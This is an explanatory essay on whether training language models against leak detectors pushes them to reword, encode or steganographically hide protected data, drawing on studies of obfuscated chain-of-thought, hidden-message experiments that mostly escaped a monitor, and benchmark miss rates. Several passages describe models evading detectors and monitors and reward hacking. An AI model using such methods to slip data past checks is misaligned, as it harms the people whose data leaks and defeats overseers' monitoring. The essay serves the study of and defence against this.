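# Whether training against leak detectors teaches models to encode what they leak

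## Leak detectors and how they enter a model's training

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, a post about research on assistants that handle private data, gives the example of an AI assistant booking a medical appointment. The assistant has to give the clinic the patient's name and relevant medical history, but it should leave out any details it holds about the patient's insurance cover that the clinic does not need.

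Suppose the developer wants to train the assistant to leave out the insurance details. One easy way is to run a leak detector, a program that scans text for protected information, over the messages the assistant writes in training, and deduct points whenever it finds, say, the policy number. After enough training, the detector stops finding anything. This could mean that the assistant no longer passes on the policy number, or that it still does in a form the detector doesn't recognise. Published experiments have produced both outcomes.

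The policy number in this example is a protected item, meaning information that the model holds and should not pass to a given recipient. Whether an item is protected depends on the recipient, since the same number can properly go to the insurer.

### Data-loss prevention and its detectors

Leak detectors are older than language models and come from data-loss prevention, the part of computer security that tries to keep sensitive data inside an organisation. The glossary of the US government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) counts both theft and leakage as data loss, and describes prevention as a system's ability to identify, monitor and protect data in use on a machine, in motion across a network, or at rest in storage. Liu and Kuhn (2010) noted in *Data Loss Prevention* that a typical enterprise sends and receives millions of emails a day. Staff could not read them all, so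 programs have to do most of the checking.

The crudest detector is a list of forbidden words, which the CNSS glossary calls a "dirty word list". The glossary adds that a second, clean list can be used with it, so that a ban on "secret" does not stop every message containing "secretary".

Detectors can match formats as well as words. A regular expression describes a string's format, such as the number and grouping of its digits, so a detector can use one to find card numbers that nobody has listed. *Root causes, ongoing difficulties, proactive prevention techniques, and emerging trends* (2023) gives card numbers, social security numbers, medical terminology and geographic information as typical targets. Many harmless strings have the same format, though, and *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022), an academic overview, criticizes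 regular expressions for high false-positive rates and limited protection. Checksums remove some of the false alarms. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so a detector can recompute it and discard any string that fails the test. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is DLP (Data Loss Prevention)?*, a vendor's page, lists both checksums and regular expressions among the usual inspection methods.

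None of this helps much with a merger plan or a doctor's letter, which has no fixed format. If the organisation already has the document, it can store fingerprints of it, which are short codes that a program computes from the text and later compares with outgoing text. A code for a whole file matches only a copy of that file, while codes for small passages can also match an excerpt in an email. Changes to the text can stop ordinary fingerprints from matching, and researchers have tried to build more robust ones. *Root causes* describes a technique that computes fingerprints from only the essential secret content, which makes it more robust to rephrasing.

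A canary is an artificial string with no legitimate use, such as a decoy password, that the owner of the data plants among real data and then watches for elsewhere. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends canaries to firms that send proprietary data to outside language models. If the string turns up in another model response, an external log or an internet forum, there has probably been a breach. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported a trial in which the industrial security firm Dragos seeded two million AI prompts with canaries and found three breaches at AI providers.

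All of these detectors match patterns (strings, formats or fingerprints) and do not judge meaning. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) complained in *Context Reasoner* that current protections for language models rely heavily on this sort of matching.

A trained classifier can flag a confidential document that nobody has fingerprinted. It learns from examples of confidential and ordinary documents, often from how frequently short sequences of words occur in each, and then sorts new text by resemblance. *A Learning oriented DLP System based on Classification Model* (2023) proposes such a system. According to *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013), classifiers need a large body of training documents and raise many false alarms, and that paper uses fingerprints instead.

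The newest kind of detector is the semantic judge, a language model that the developer asks whether a text conveys the protected item in any wording. A semantic judge could in principle flag a sentence that describes a patient's insurance cover without quoting any number from the policy. It costs more to run than a pattern match, and it can make mistakes.

### Agents with access to secrets

Leaks by models have become a practical problem because developers now give AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) access to mailboxes, code repositories and internal databases. In November 2026, Together AI told customers about an incident involving prompts they had sent to its model-hosting service in June and July (*Security event*, 2026). Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that one of the company's own coding agents had put a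 credential into a public code repository, and that the credential opened a private store of customer prompts. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* gives the same account of the agent's part.

An automated scanner recognised the credential, and the company withdrew it. By then an outsider had downloaded the prompts, searched them for further credentials and tested the ones that looked usable, including five Dragos canaries. Neither account suggests that the agent disguised anything. Faisal reports that one of Together AI's remedies was to check all proposed code changes for credentials.

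A case at Meta the same year is less clear. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reported that an agent had acted without approval, exposing company and user data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reported that the exposure came after an engineer followed an agent's flawed advice. The engineer had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had the agent analyse it.

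Incidents like these give developers a reason to train the agent itself not to leak information, as well as to monitor it with scanners. A detector they already own is an obvious tool for that training.

### Blocking, scoring and training

A developer can use one and the same detector to block output, to score a model or to train it.

Blocking happens in deployment, where the detector checks the model's outgoing messages and stops any that it flags. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker can work this way when an agent calls it before acting. It has a language model list each piece of information about to pass from one party to another and mark it "allow" or "withhold". Blocking can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) describes a bug that let Microsoft's office assistant summarise emails labelled confidential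 despite active data-loss-prevention policies.

In an evaluation, the detector counts leaks over a set of test cases and the developer reports a leak rate. Microsoft's researchers measured this rate for OpenAI's o3 on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of situations in which an assistant could reveal something private. With a general instruction to be discreet, o3 leaked in 17.4% of cases when it worked with two tools in the static version of the test, and in 24.3% in a live version where the agent operated real services such as Gmail. Adding PrivacyChecker to the instructions lowered the rates to 7.3% and 6.7% without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

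When a detector is used in training, its verdict affects the model's weights. A leak penalty reduces the training reward when a detector flags the output. This makes flagged messages rarer, regardless of what the model writes instead. A gate leaves the model as likely as before to write the offending message, and a test only records it.

A developer learns little by scoring a model with the detector that trained it. Suppose the detector flagged 30 of 100 test bookings before training and one afterwards. The drop would be decent evidence that the assistant leaks less if the detector had played no part in training. But if the detector was used in training, the drop shows only that the assistant now writes fewer messages that this detector flags, which is what it was rewarded for. A held-out detector, which the developer uses only for evaluation, gives better evidence. Lan, Inan and colleagues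 (2025) went some way towards this in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*. They trained with a keyword-based reward on about 700 synthetic examples, then measured leaks on PrivacyLens, which has its own cases and human annotations.

### What a penalty does to the model

Developers usually apply such a penalty through reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A reward function gives each output a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats over many prompts. Developers don't have to show the model a correct answer. It learns only from the outputs it samples and the score each one receives.

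For the appointment, the reward might be

r = t − λd

where t is 1 if the booking succeeds and 0 if it fails, d is 1 if the detector flags the message and 0 if it does not, and λ sets the size of the leak penalty. With λ = 1, a successful booking that quotes the policy number in plain digits earns 0. A successful booking without it earns 1, and a message too vague for the clinic to act on earns 0 again. The update therefore favours the booking that leaves the number out. What the clinic actually learned about the patient's insurance appears nowhere in the formula, though. Only the detector's verdict does.

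Most training runs also include a term that keeps the model near its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities, π, have moved from those of the starting model, π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the trained model writes. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where the developer chooses β. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Developers include this term to preserve the model's language and general abilities while the reward changes one aspect of its behaviour.

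The effect of the KL term has an exact form, at least for an idealised run that reaches the best possible trade-off. The final probability of each output is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies an output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds against another output by about 22,000. If nearly everything else scores a point less, an output that the starting model would have written once in a thousand tries becomes dominant, but one it would have written once in a billion tries stays rare. Real runs only approximate this, and an output that never comes up in sampling receives no reward.

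A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), for example, has the model reason explicitly about what it may share before it turns to the user's request. A detector can scan that reasoning as well as the answer. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding model passes its tests by rewriting them. A model would also be reward hacking if it slipped a protected item past the detector to collect the full reward.

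### When sharing is proper

A word list forbids a string in every setting, but whether information should be kept private usually depends on the setting. Under contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, sharing is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting. PrivacyChecker applies the theory by recording five entries for every flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the attribute (the type of information) and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is shared, such as confidentiality). In the appointment case, the assistant is the sender, the clinic is the recipient and the patient is the subject, so medical history is an appropriate attribute to share. If the recipient is a restaurant where the assistant is reserving a table, the same history is a protected item.

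Models do not reliably limit what they share to what a task requires. Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (August 2026) discusses CIMemories, a benchmark that gives models synthetic user profiles with over 100 attributes each, any of which may be essential to one task and improper to share in another. The worst of the frontier models tested improperly disclosed 69% of attributes. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40. They reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different attributes on different runs. Instructions to mind privacy did not solve the problem and instead pushed models towards sharing everything or nothing.

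A model could also avoid any leak penalty by sharing nothing, but then it wouldn't get the appointment. When Microsoft's researchers had models reason about privacy before answering, leaks generally fell, but the models sometimes withheld information that the task required. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the researchers therefore rewarded models for completing the task with appropriate information and penalised only inappropriate disclosures.

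## Withholding, rewording and encoding: what counts as a leak

A pattern-based detector reports only whether it found a match. If it finds none in the assistant's message to the clinic, the assistant may have kept the patient's insurance details private, but several other explanations are possible, including that it reworded or encoded them.

| Outcome | In the appointment case | Who learns the insurance details |
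|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The assistant books the visit and leaves the details out | Nobody |
| Refusal or failure | The assistant declines, or writes too little for the clinic to act on | Nobody |
| Reworded disclosure | The message describes the patient's cover in words the detector does not look for | Anyone who reads it |
| Encoded disclosure | The message contains the policy number in an altered form, and looks odd | A reader who knows the code or works it out |
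| Steganographic disclosure | The message looks like an ordinary booking request but has the number hidden in it | A reader who knows that something is there and how to get it out |
| Unscanned channel | The email is clean, but the details go into a form field or a log | Whoever reads the form or the log |
| Thematic leakage | The details colour the message, which keeps returning to the cost of the visit | A reader who guesses well |

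All of these except refusal and failure receive the full point under the reward r = t − λd, because the booking succeeds and the detector does not fire.

### Leaving out, rewording and changing channel

A refusal is also a form of withholding, since nobody learns the protected item from it, but it gets its own row because it lowers the leak rate without making the assistant any better at keeping secrets while it works. Microsoft's experiments with privacy reasoning show why leak rates need to be read alongside helpfulness scores. For Mistral-7B-IT, a small open model, the reasoning lowered the leak rate on PrivacyLens from 47.9% to 28.8%. It also lowered the helpfulness score (out of 3) from 1.78 to 1.17, so some of the reduction in leaks probably came from the model being less helpful. After the reinforcement learning stage, the leak rate was 31.1% and the helpfulness score was 1.84, so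 the model kept most of the reduction in leaks and was as helpful as it had been originally.

Withholding can also be hard to separate from rewording, because a single fact often contains both something the recipient needs and something private. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, gives the example of Avi, who has an oncology appointment from ten to eleven. A colleague arranging a meeting needs to know that Avi is busy then. "Avi is unavailable from ten to eleven" withholds the medical part, whereas "Avi is seeing a cancer specialist at ten" reveals it. A detector that looks for the word "oncology" passes both. In the benchmark's tests, warning agents that the details were sensitive wasn't enough. Giving them the sanitised version of the fact helped most.

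The booking assistant has the same problem if the patient's policy does not cover the visit, because asking the clinic to bill the patient directly hints at the lack of cover. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on privacy in agents that use tools, accepts a disclosure only if it suits the recipient and the task requires it. The clinic has to know where to send the bill, so the request is fine. A list of the treatments that the policy excludes is a leak however the assistant words it, because the test is what the clinic learns.

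*The Claws in Plain Sight* is mainly about tool calls, in which an agent fills in values and sends them to an outside program. An agent may be allowed to read the insurance record but not to pass it to a third-party booking service. If the detector scans only emails, the agent can send the policy number to that service in plain digits without being caught. The chain of thought can also be an unscanned channel. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers* that agents' reasoning is difficult to control and can leak private information to outside parties. They trained models to follow instructions in their reasoning as well as in their answers. A leak through an unscanned channel is simpler to fix than an encoded one, because the developer can run the existing detector on that channel.

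### When hidden reasoning counts as steganographic

Much of the experimental work on disguise concerns the chain of thought, where the worry is that a model will hide its reasoning from the people overseeing it. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, set two conditions for calling a chain of thought steganographic to a monitor:

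- The reasoning is obfuscated, meaning that the monitor cannot detect it.
- The text is load-bearing, meaning that the model uses specific tokens (words or parts of words) in it to solve the task.

Suppose the assistant has to choose a clinic the patient's policy covers, and the developer penalises any mention of the policy in its reasoning. If the assistant invents a shorthand for the insurer, writes it down and uses it to pick a covered clinic, its reasoning meets both conditions.

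The load-bearing condition excludes two other ways in which the reasoning could stop triggering the monitor. First, the chain of thought could become vacuous, so that it plays no part in the answer. An empty chain of thought is the extreme case, and Skaf and colleagues expect something like it when a developer penalises the reasoning and puts no pressure on the result. Second, the reasoning could be internalised. A language model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, so writing more tokens gives it more computation, even if the tokens are meaningless. The assistant could work out the right clinic in those extra passes while writing filler, and any other filler would work equally well.

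In *NEST* (Karpov, 2026), models had to solve problems while hiding their working inside an answer to an unrelated question. As a baseline, they instead wrote 400 full stops before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems only with the full stops and none only with hidden working that escaped the monitor. A right answer after strange text is therefore weak evidence that the text carried the reasoning. A better test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes.

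The difference matters to a developer. Load-bearing text still contains the reasoning, so a better monitor might be able to read it. If the reasoning is internalised, the developer would have to look inside the network, because the text doesn't contain it.

Skaf and colleagues stress that the obfuscation condition depends entirely on the choice of monitor. Their monitor checks for forbidden strings, so any reasoning without those strings counts as obfuscated, even if it uses a plain synonym. They chose this monitor partly because it leaves no doubt about whether obfuscation has occurred, but it also means that "obfuscated" can describe text that anyone would understand immediately.

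Other researchers think "steganographic" is too strong a word for this. For Karpov, true steganography requires concealing that anything is hidden, whereas Skaf's models produced "ciphered reasoning", readable symbols with shifted meanings that questioning could expose. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, likewise class it as encoded reasoning that is not made to look innocuous. The objection seems right, and it changes what the result means for leak detectors. An odd-looking substitute can get past a word list, but an attentive reader would still notice something, whereas ordinary-looking text would give that reader no reason to look twice.

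In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) define steganography relative to a reader. They compare a receiver who can decode a message with a "sentinel", a trusted reader of similar ability who does not know the code. A message is steganographic, relative to a given sentinel and task, if it helps the receiver with that task more than it helps the sentinel. They call the difference the steganographic gap. The task matters as much as the reader. In one test, they enciphered the words but not the numerals in a set of reasoning traces. Another model could still use the traces to answer maths questions, but had much more trouble telling whether they contained remarks about being evaluated. By the same logic, one message to the clinic could hide the policy number but reveal the patient's cover, or the reverse.

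Some codes work even for a reader that was not trained to use them. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data English applicants always failed and Welsh ones always succeeded, and the researchers penalised summaries that named a nationality. The model learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh ones in a positive tone, and reached about 90% accuracy, when the legitimate rule (income above expenses) would have given 70%. The untrained version of the model predicted the decisions from those summaries just as well as the trained one, at about 88%, so the paper's definition does not count this as steganography. Neither version could recover the applicant's nationality from the summary, even though nationality had shaped the text and determined the outcome.

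### Hiding from an overseer and writing to an outsider

A leak carries information from a model to somebody else, who has to be able to read it, whereas a chain of thought carries information to the same model a few lines later.

In training on chains of thought, the same model writes and reads the code, so it can learn to produce the disguise and respond to it in parallel, as Skaf and colleagues point out. If the code fails, the answer comes out wrong and the reward drops. The clinic's receptionist gets no such training. If the assistant scrambles the policy number in a way the receptionist cannot undo, it earns the same reward as it would for leaving the number out, and the receptionist learns nothing in either case. An encoded leak needs a recipient who can decode it, perhaps another copy of the model or an outsider who agreed on a code beforehand. An experiment on hidden reasoning shows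 that a penalty can push a model into a private notation when the model itself is the reader, but it does not show that such a recipient exists.

In another respect, though, experiments on reasoning make encoding a leak look harder than it is. Schulz and colleagues separated three abilities. Steganographic messaging is hiding information in ordinary-looking text. Encoded reasoning is working something out in an illegible form, with no attempt at concealment. Steganographic reasoning combines the two by having the model work on one problem in text that appears to be about another. Models readily learned messaging and encoded reasoning from prompts, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on worked examples. They mostly failed to learn steganographic reasoning, except on a puzzle about packing items, in which the visible answer contains many arbitrary choices. With worked examples, steganographic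 reasoning took between 2.4 and 20 times as many training steps as messaging, and some models never learned it within the training budget.

To leak the policy number, the assistant only has to pass on a number it already has. It doesn't need to calculate anything in encoded form, so the finding that hidden reasoning is hard offers little reassurance. In one of Karpov's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single digits in answers to everyday questions without a mistake, and a monitor based on another strong model caught only about one in a hundred of its single-digit messages. Policy numbers are close to eight digits long, but the test was easier than a real leak in one way, because its digits formed a regular sequence.

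It was also easier in a more important way, because the reader was given the method. Karpov's prompt told the model what method to use, and a program that knew the method decoded the output. When Schulz and colleagues let a model design its own scheme, the reader was a fresh copy of the same model that had been given a description of the scheme. These studies show that models can write hidden messages when someone has prepared a reader to decode them. Neither study tested whether a leak penalty would lead a model to a code that an unprepared recipient could use.

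### Secret words that shape a story

The definitions so far assume that an item is either in the message or not. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a case that challenges this assumption. They gave a model one of 15 secret words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", told it not to mention the word or hint at it in any way, and asked it to write a short story. A second model, by default another instance of the writer, then saw two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers ran 420 trials per writer and showed every pair in both orders, since some models tend to pick whichever story comes first.

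None of the stories contained the secret word, but readers still matched word to story 79.3% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 77.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some stories gave obvious clues. When the secret was "violin", for example, Sonnet wrote about a slender stringed instrument and a bow. For GPT-5.4, the fifth main model, readers were right 41.9% of the time, significantly below chance, so its stories steered them towards the wrong answer. In a harder version, the reader had no candidates and up to 20 guesses, and named the exact word in 14 of 30 trials for Opus and 1 of 30 for GPT-5.4.

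The researchers then gave a stronger instruction, to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret. Readers named the word in only 2 of 210 trials across seven models, down from 45. But for most models, readers' accuracy on the two-way choice fell far below chance, to 25.0% for Opus and 8.8% for GPT-5.4, because the models now wrote about things conspicuously far from the secret. Told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a furious man who smashes a plate and drives off at speed. A reader who knew about the instruction could reverse each answer and be right 75% of the time for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek was the exception, at 47.5%, which is not distinguishable from chance.

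Avoidance can also reveal a secret when a reader compares several texts. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse whatever the secret word was, unless it was "lighthouse", in which case Sonnet wrote about a hospital waiting room.

Short jokes showed no leakage. Readers scored between 46% and 55%, largely because the models told the same few stock jokes regardless of the secret. Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Length alone doesn't explain the difference from stories, because five-paragraph essays were nearly as long, at about 380 words, and readers still stayed near chance for every model except Llama. Stories leave many more choices open, such as the setting, characters and imagery, and the secret can influence any of them. A booking request leaves few choices open, so it probably resembles the jokes and essays more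 than the stories. An agent writing long reports would be more likely to leak. Holtzman and West illustrate the risk with a financial assistant that knows its company is short of capital and lets phrases about running out of money slip into a report on something else.

The percentages can also suggest more leakage than there is. A reader who is right 79% of the time on an even two-way choice gains

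1 + 0.79 log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 log₂ 0.21 ≈ 0.26 bits

of information, where a full bit would settle the choice. A random ten-digit policy number contains about 33 bits. The stories must hold more than a quarter of a bit, given how often readers named the exact word, but they could do so because words like "violin" come with a setting and a vocabulary. When the researchers drew ordinary nouns at random from a frequency list, the four models that had scored above chance dropped to between 60% and 70%. A policy number has no associations at all. "The patient has very poor cover" has plenty, and this is the kind of protected item that thematic leakage threatens.

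If a reader can name the word from the story, the story is a leak by any definition based on what the recipient learns, and the violin story is close to an ordinary reworded disclosure. A two-way score of 79% indicates a partial leak, because the reader does better than chance but is still sometimes wrong. Both are much harder to describe as encodings, because no reader needed a key. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 86.7% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did, so the signal was open to other models and a stronger reader found more of it. The avoidance stories are closer to encodings, because a reader has to know about the instruction to interpret them correctly. But that instruction was given to the writer, which did not arrange a code of its own.

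Two further results suggest that the models were not trying to signal anything. For Opus, the readers' score was 78% whether or not the prompt asked for secrecy, so the prohibition cannot have caused the leakage. When the researchers told models to concentrate on a decoy word, the stories shifted towards it. For Llama, the readers' score fell to 51% for the real secret and was 71% for the decoy. The theme seems to follow whatever the model is attending to. A model trying to reveal the secret would have had no reason to switch to the decoy.

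### Does encoding require intent?

Encoding could be defined to require intent, which would exclude thematic leakage because nobody meant it. This has some merit, since any fact that influences a text leaves some trace in it, and without a further condition every trace would count as a code. Anwar and colleagues concede that their measure has this weakness. A gap between receiver and sentinel can mean that the sender hid something, or only that the sentinel is worse at interpreting the text, so they suggest trying several sentinels of different ability to see whether the gap persists.

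Intent is hard to establish in a model, and people use the word for different things. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines it precisely, without relying on inner experience. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

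In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes Y if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have set it]

where U is the agent's utility, and if no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality.

To apply this to the reward r = t − λd with λ = 1, let π be a booking message that disguises the policy number. It earns 1, while quoting the number plainly earns 0. If the detector were guaranteed not to fire, plain quotation would also earn 1, so an agent that maximised this reward would intend to evade the detector. It would not intend the clinic to learn the number, because leaving the number out already earns 1 with no outcome fixed, and so the empty set satisfies the inequality. The reward therefore gives an agent reason to evade the detector but no reason to inform anyone. A trained model need not be a pure maximiser of its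 training reward, so this result shows what the reward encourages but doesn't establish what a particular model is doing.

To find that out, Ward and colleagues change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 gave advice about aspirin instead, which suggests that the first answer was intended to get the user help. A developer could test the booking assistant in the same way by switching off the detector to see whether the number returns to plain digits, or by telling the assistant that the clinic already has the number.

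Such tests can mislead. In the paper's example, GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn how to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was. The test would have a similar problem with the booking assistant. Telling it that the clinic already has the policy number also suggests that the clinic is allowed to have it, so even an honest assistant might then start quoting the number openly.

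Even a clean result would leave open whether the model planned to conceal anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining opens the door, which is conditioned deception. A poker player's bluff is tactical, because the player is thinking about what the opponent will believe. They discuss an earlier version of the loan experiment, in which a model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more critically once a monitor penalised naming the nationality. The model might have planned to conceal the information, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harshly about certain applicants with no awareness of why. Smith and colleagues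 guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they say that telling would take further investigation. They also think that such questions may not have a definite answer for current models.

Intent can also belong to the designer. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward's definition but applies it to the algorithm's design, so an outcome counts as intended if the developer built the algorithm that way in order to produce it. This standard is reasonable for assigning blame but works poorly for classifying messages, because a developer who adds a leak penalty in good faith has not intended any disguise, even if the trained model disguises everything.

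It seems better, then, to define encoding without intent. A message encodes an item if the item determines the message's form in a regular way, and only readers who know the regularity can recover the item. This definition excludes most thematic leakage, which readers can understand without special knowledge, and includes codes that a model uses without intending to. It also lets researchers answer the main questions from behaviour alone. They can measure whether a recipient learns the item and whether that requires a key. They can also vary the item to see whether the text changes with it, and compare the trained model with a copy trained without the penalty to see whether the penalty caused the encoding.

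Intent still helps predict what a model will do next. If the assistant has only learned a habit of altering policy numbers, a detector that recognises the altered form should catch it until further training changes the habit. An assistant that plans around the detector might start altering the numbers in a different way as soon as it had information about the new detector, and might also behave well whenever it detected signs of a test.

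## What pattern-based detectors miss

Training doesn't penalize the booking assistant for leaks the detector misses, so the share of leaks that a pattern-based detector misses before such training roughly measures how much room the penalty leaves for leaking. In published measurements, this share ranges from about 5% to 80%. Much of the variation seems to come from the kind of information leaked and how much information the detector has about it.

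### Limits known from data-loss prevention

Research on data-loss prevention described the main gaps before companies began using AI agents. *TIDF-DLPM* (2022), a paper on statistical leak detection, points out that regular expressions find only text that follows a rule, and that fingerprints can fail once the text differs from the original. *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* reports that statistical methods can recognise a sensitive document even after extreme modification, but that few systems use them. *Root causes, ongoing difficulties, proactive prevention techniques, and emerging trends* describes one such method, which breaks the outgoing text and the protected text into short sequences and scores the similarity of the two collections.

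Detectors can also fail when only a small part of a document is confidential. According to *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, a trained classifier misses a confidential passage in an otherwise ordinary report because it judges the document by its overall statistics. An agent's leak can be as small as one clause in an email, which leaves little text to match even when the detector fingerprints short passages.

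Broader rules would catch more leaks, but developers have good reasons to keep rules narrow. Broad rules also flag harmless text. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) found in *AgentLeak*, a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems, that internal ticket numbers could set off their check for US social security numbers. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, count a format match as a leak only if a checksum confirms it, which leaves identifiers without a checksum to other methods. False alarms in training also teach the model the wrong behaviour. For example, a rule that flags every ten-digit number would penalise the assistant for giving the clinic the patient's phone number.

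A detector can also fit one set of outputs too closely. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of agents that hand work to one another, the researchers read all 144 outputs from one experiment and built their list of forbidden phrases and aliases from them. The list caught every leak in those outputs, but the researchers did not expect it to be complete elsewhere. They added a semantic judge to find paraphrases and text that reveals only the category of a secret.

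### How much gets through

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, prompted agents to reveal private content from their memory, retrieved documents and tools. They scored 200 of the outputs by hand as 0 (no leak), 1 (a partial leak that an attacker could use) or 2 (a complete leak). Half of the outputs leaked something. The exact-match rule caught all 88 complete leaks but missed all 12 partial ones. A 12% miss rate in a sample of 100 leaks is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 20%.

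The 12% is also a poor guide to ordinary use. The paper prints only one of the 12 examples. In it, the model repeated part of the protected text word for word rather than rewording it, and the rule recorded no match because the rest was absent. A scanner with that phrase on its list would have caught it. The prompts also pressed the agents to quote exactly, which makes verbatim leaks more common. When Huang and colleagues removed the extraction cues from the prompts for their tool-using agent, it leaked in at most 6.7% of trials, whichever model it used.

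Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) compared a verbatim rule with a semantic judge on a much larger scale in *SSP-Bench*. They planted synthetic names, phone numbers and other personal details in legal and medical documents, then gave 24 models tasks that invited them to repeat the details. The rule flagged a response if it contained an exact copy of any targeted detail. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, also looked for paraphrases and near-matches. The two gave the same verdict on 94.3% of responses and disagreed on the other 5,305.

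The rule and the judge disagreed in both directions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule counted 53.9% of responses as safe and the judge only 44.4%, because the model had often reprinted the details in a different layout, which removed the exact string but left the information readable. For the Qwen 3.5 models, the rule was stricter by 4 to 7 percentage points. These models listed the personal details in their visible reasoning, then replaced them with placeholders in the final answer. The rule flagged the reasoning, while the judge gave the models credit for removing the details from the answer.

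The right verdict in the Qwen case depends on who can see the reasoning. If the clinic receives only the final email, it learns none of the details, but if an outside contractor can open a log of the reasoning, the details have leaked. Averages hide disagreements like this one. Across the 24 models, the rule found leaks in 66.6% of responses and the judge in 64.8%, so a reader who saw only the averages might conclude that exact matching misses nothing.

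Deniz and colleagues report gaps of 7.0 points for gpt-oss-120b and 6.5 for the smaller gpt-oss model, although they write that the remaining models differ by no more than a few points. The judge was more lenient than the rule both times. Since gpt-oss-120b was also the judge, it may have been lenient towards its own answers, but leaks in the reasoning could also explain the gap.

Overall agreement is high in large part because of the material. Even when asked to rewrite a patient record in their own words, the models repeated a planted detail exactly in 93.9% of cases on average. A phone number has few natural paraphrases, unlike a diagnosis, which can be worded in many ways.

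AgentLeak includes both kinds of information, and its figure is far higher. Its scenarios come from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and give the agents a median of 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needs about three. The sensitive values include artificial markers, fake identifiers in a valid format and facts in ordinary language. The detector searches for the markers, then for known formats such as card numbers and diagnosis codes, and finally uses a semantic judge. Each leak counts towards the first method that catches it.

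| Method | Leaks caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | 18 | 8% |
| Formats | 24 | 10% |
| Semantic judge | 184 | 82% |

On a separate test set of 1,000 text segments, markers and formats together found 18% of the leaks, while the judge alone found 92.6%. The leaks that matching missed were often plain rewordings of the record. A model would write that a patient was being treated for diabetes where the record had a diagnosis code, or that a balance exceeded $50,000 where the record had the exact sum. These rewordings look like ordinary summarising, and nobody had trained the models against the detector.

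The 82% depends partly on the benchmark's design, because the first two methods could not catch a fact that had neither a marker nor a format. The breakdown also covers only 226 leaks, although more than 3,400 runs leaked something.

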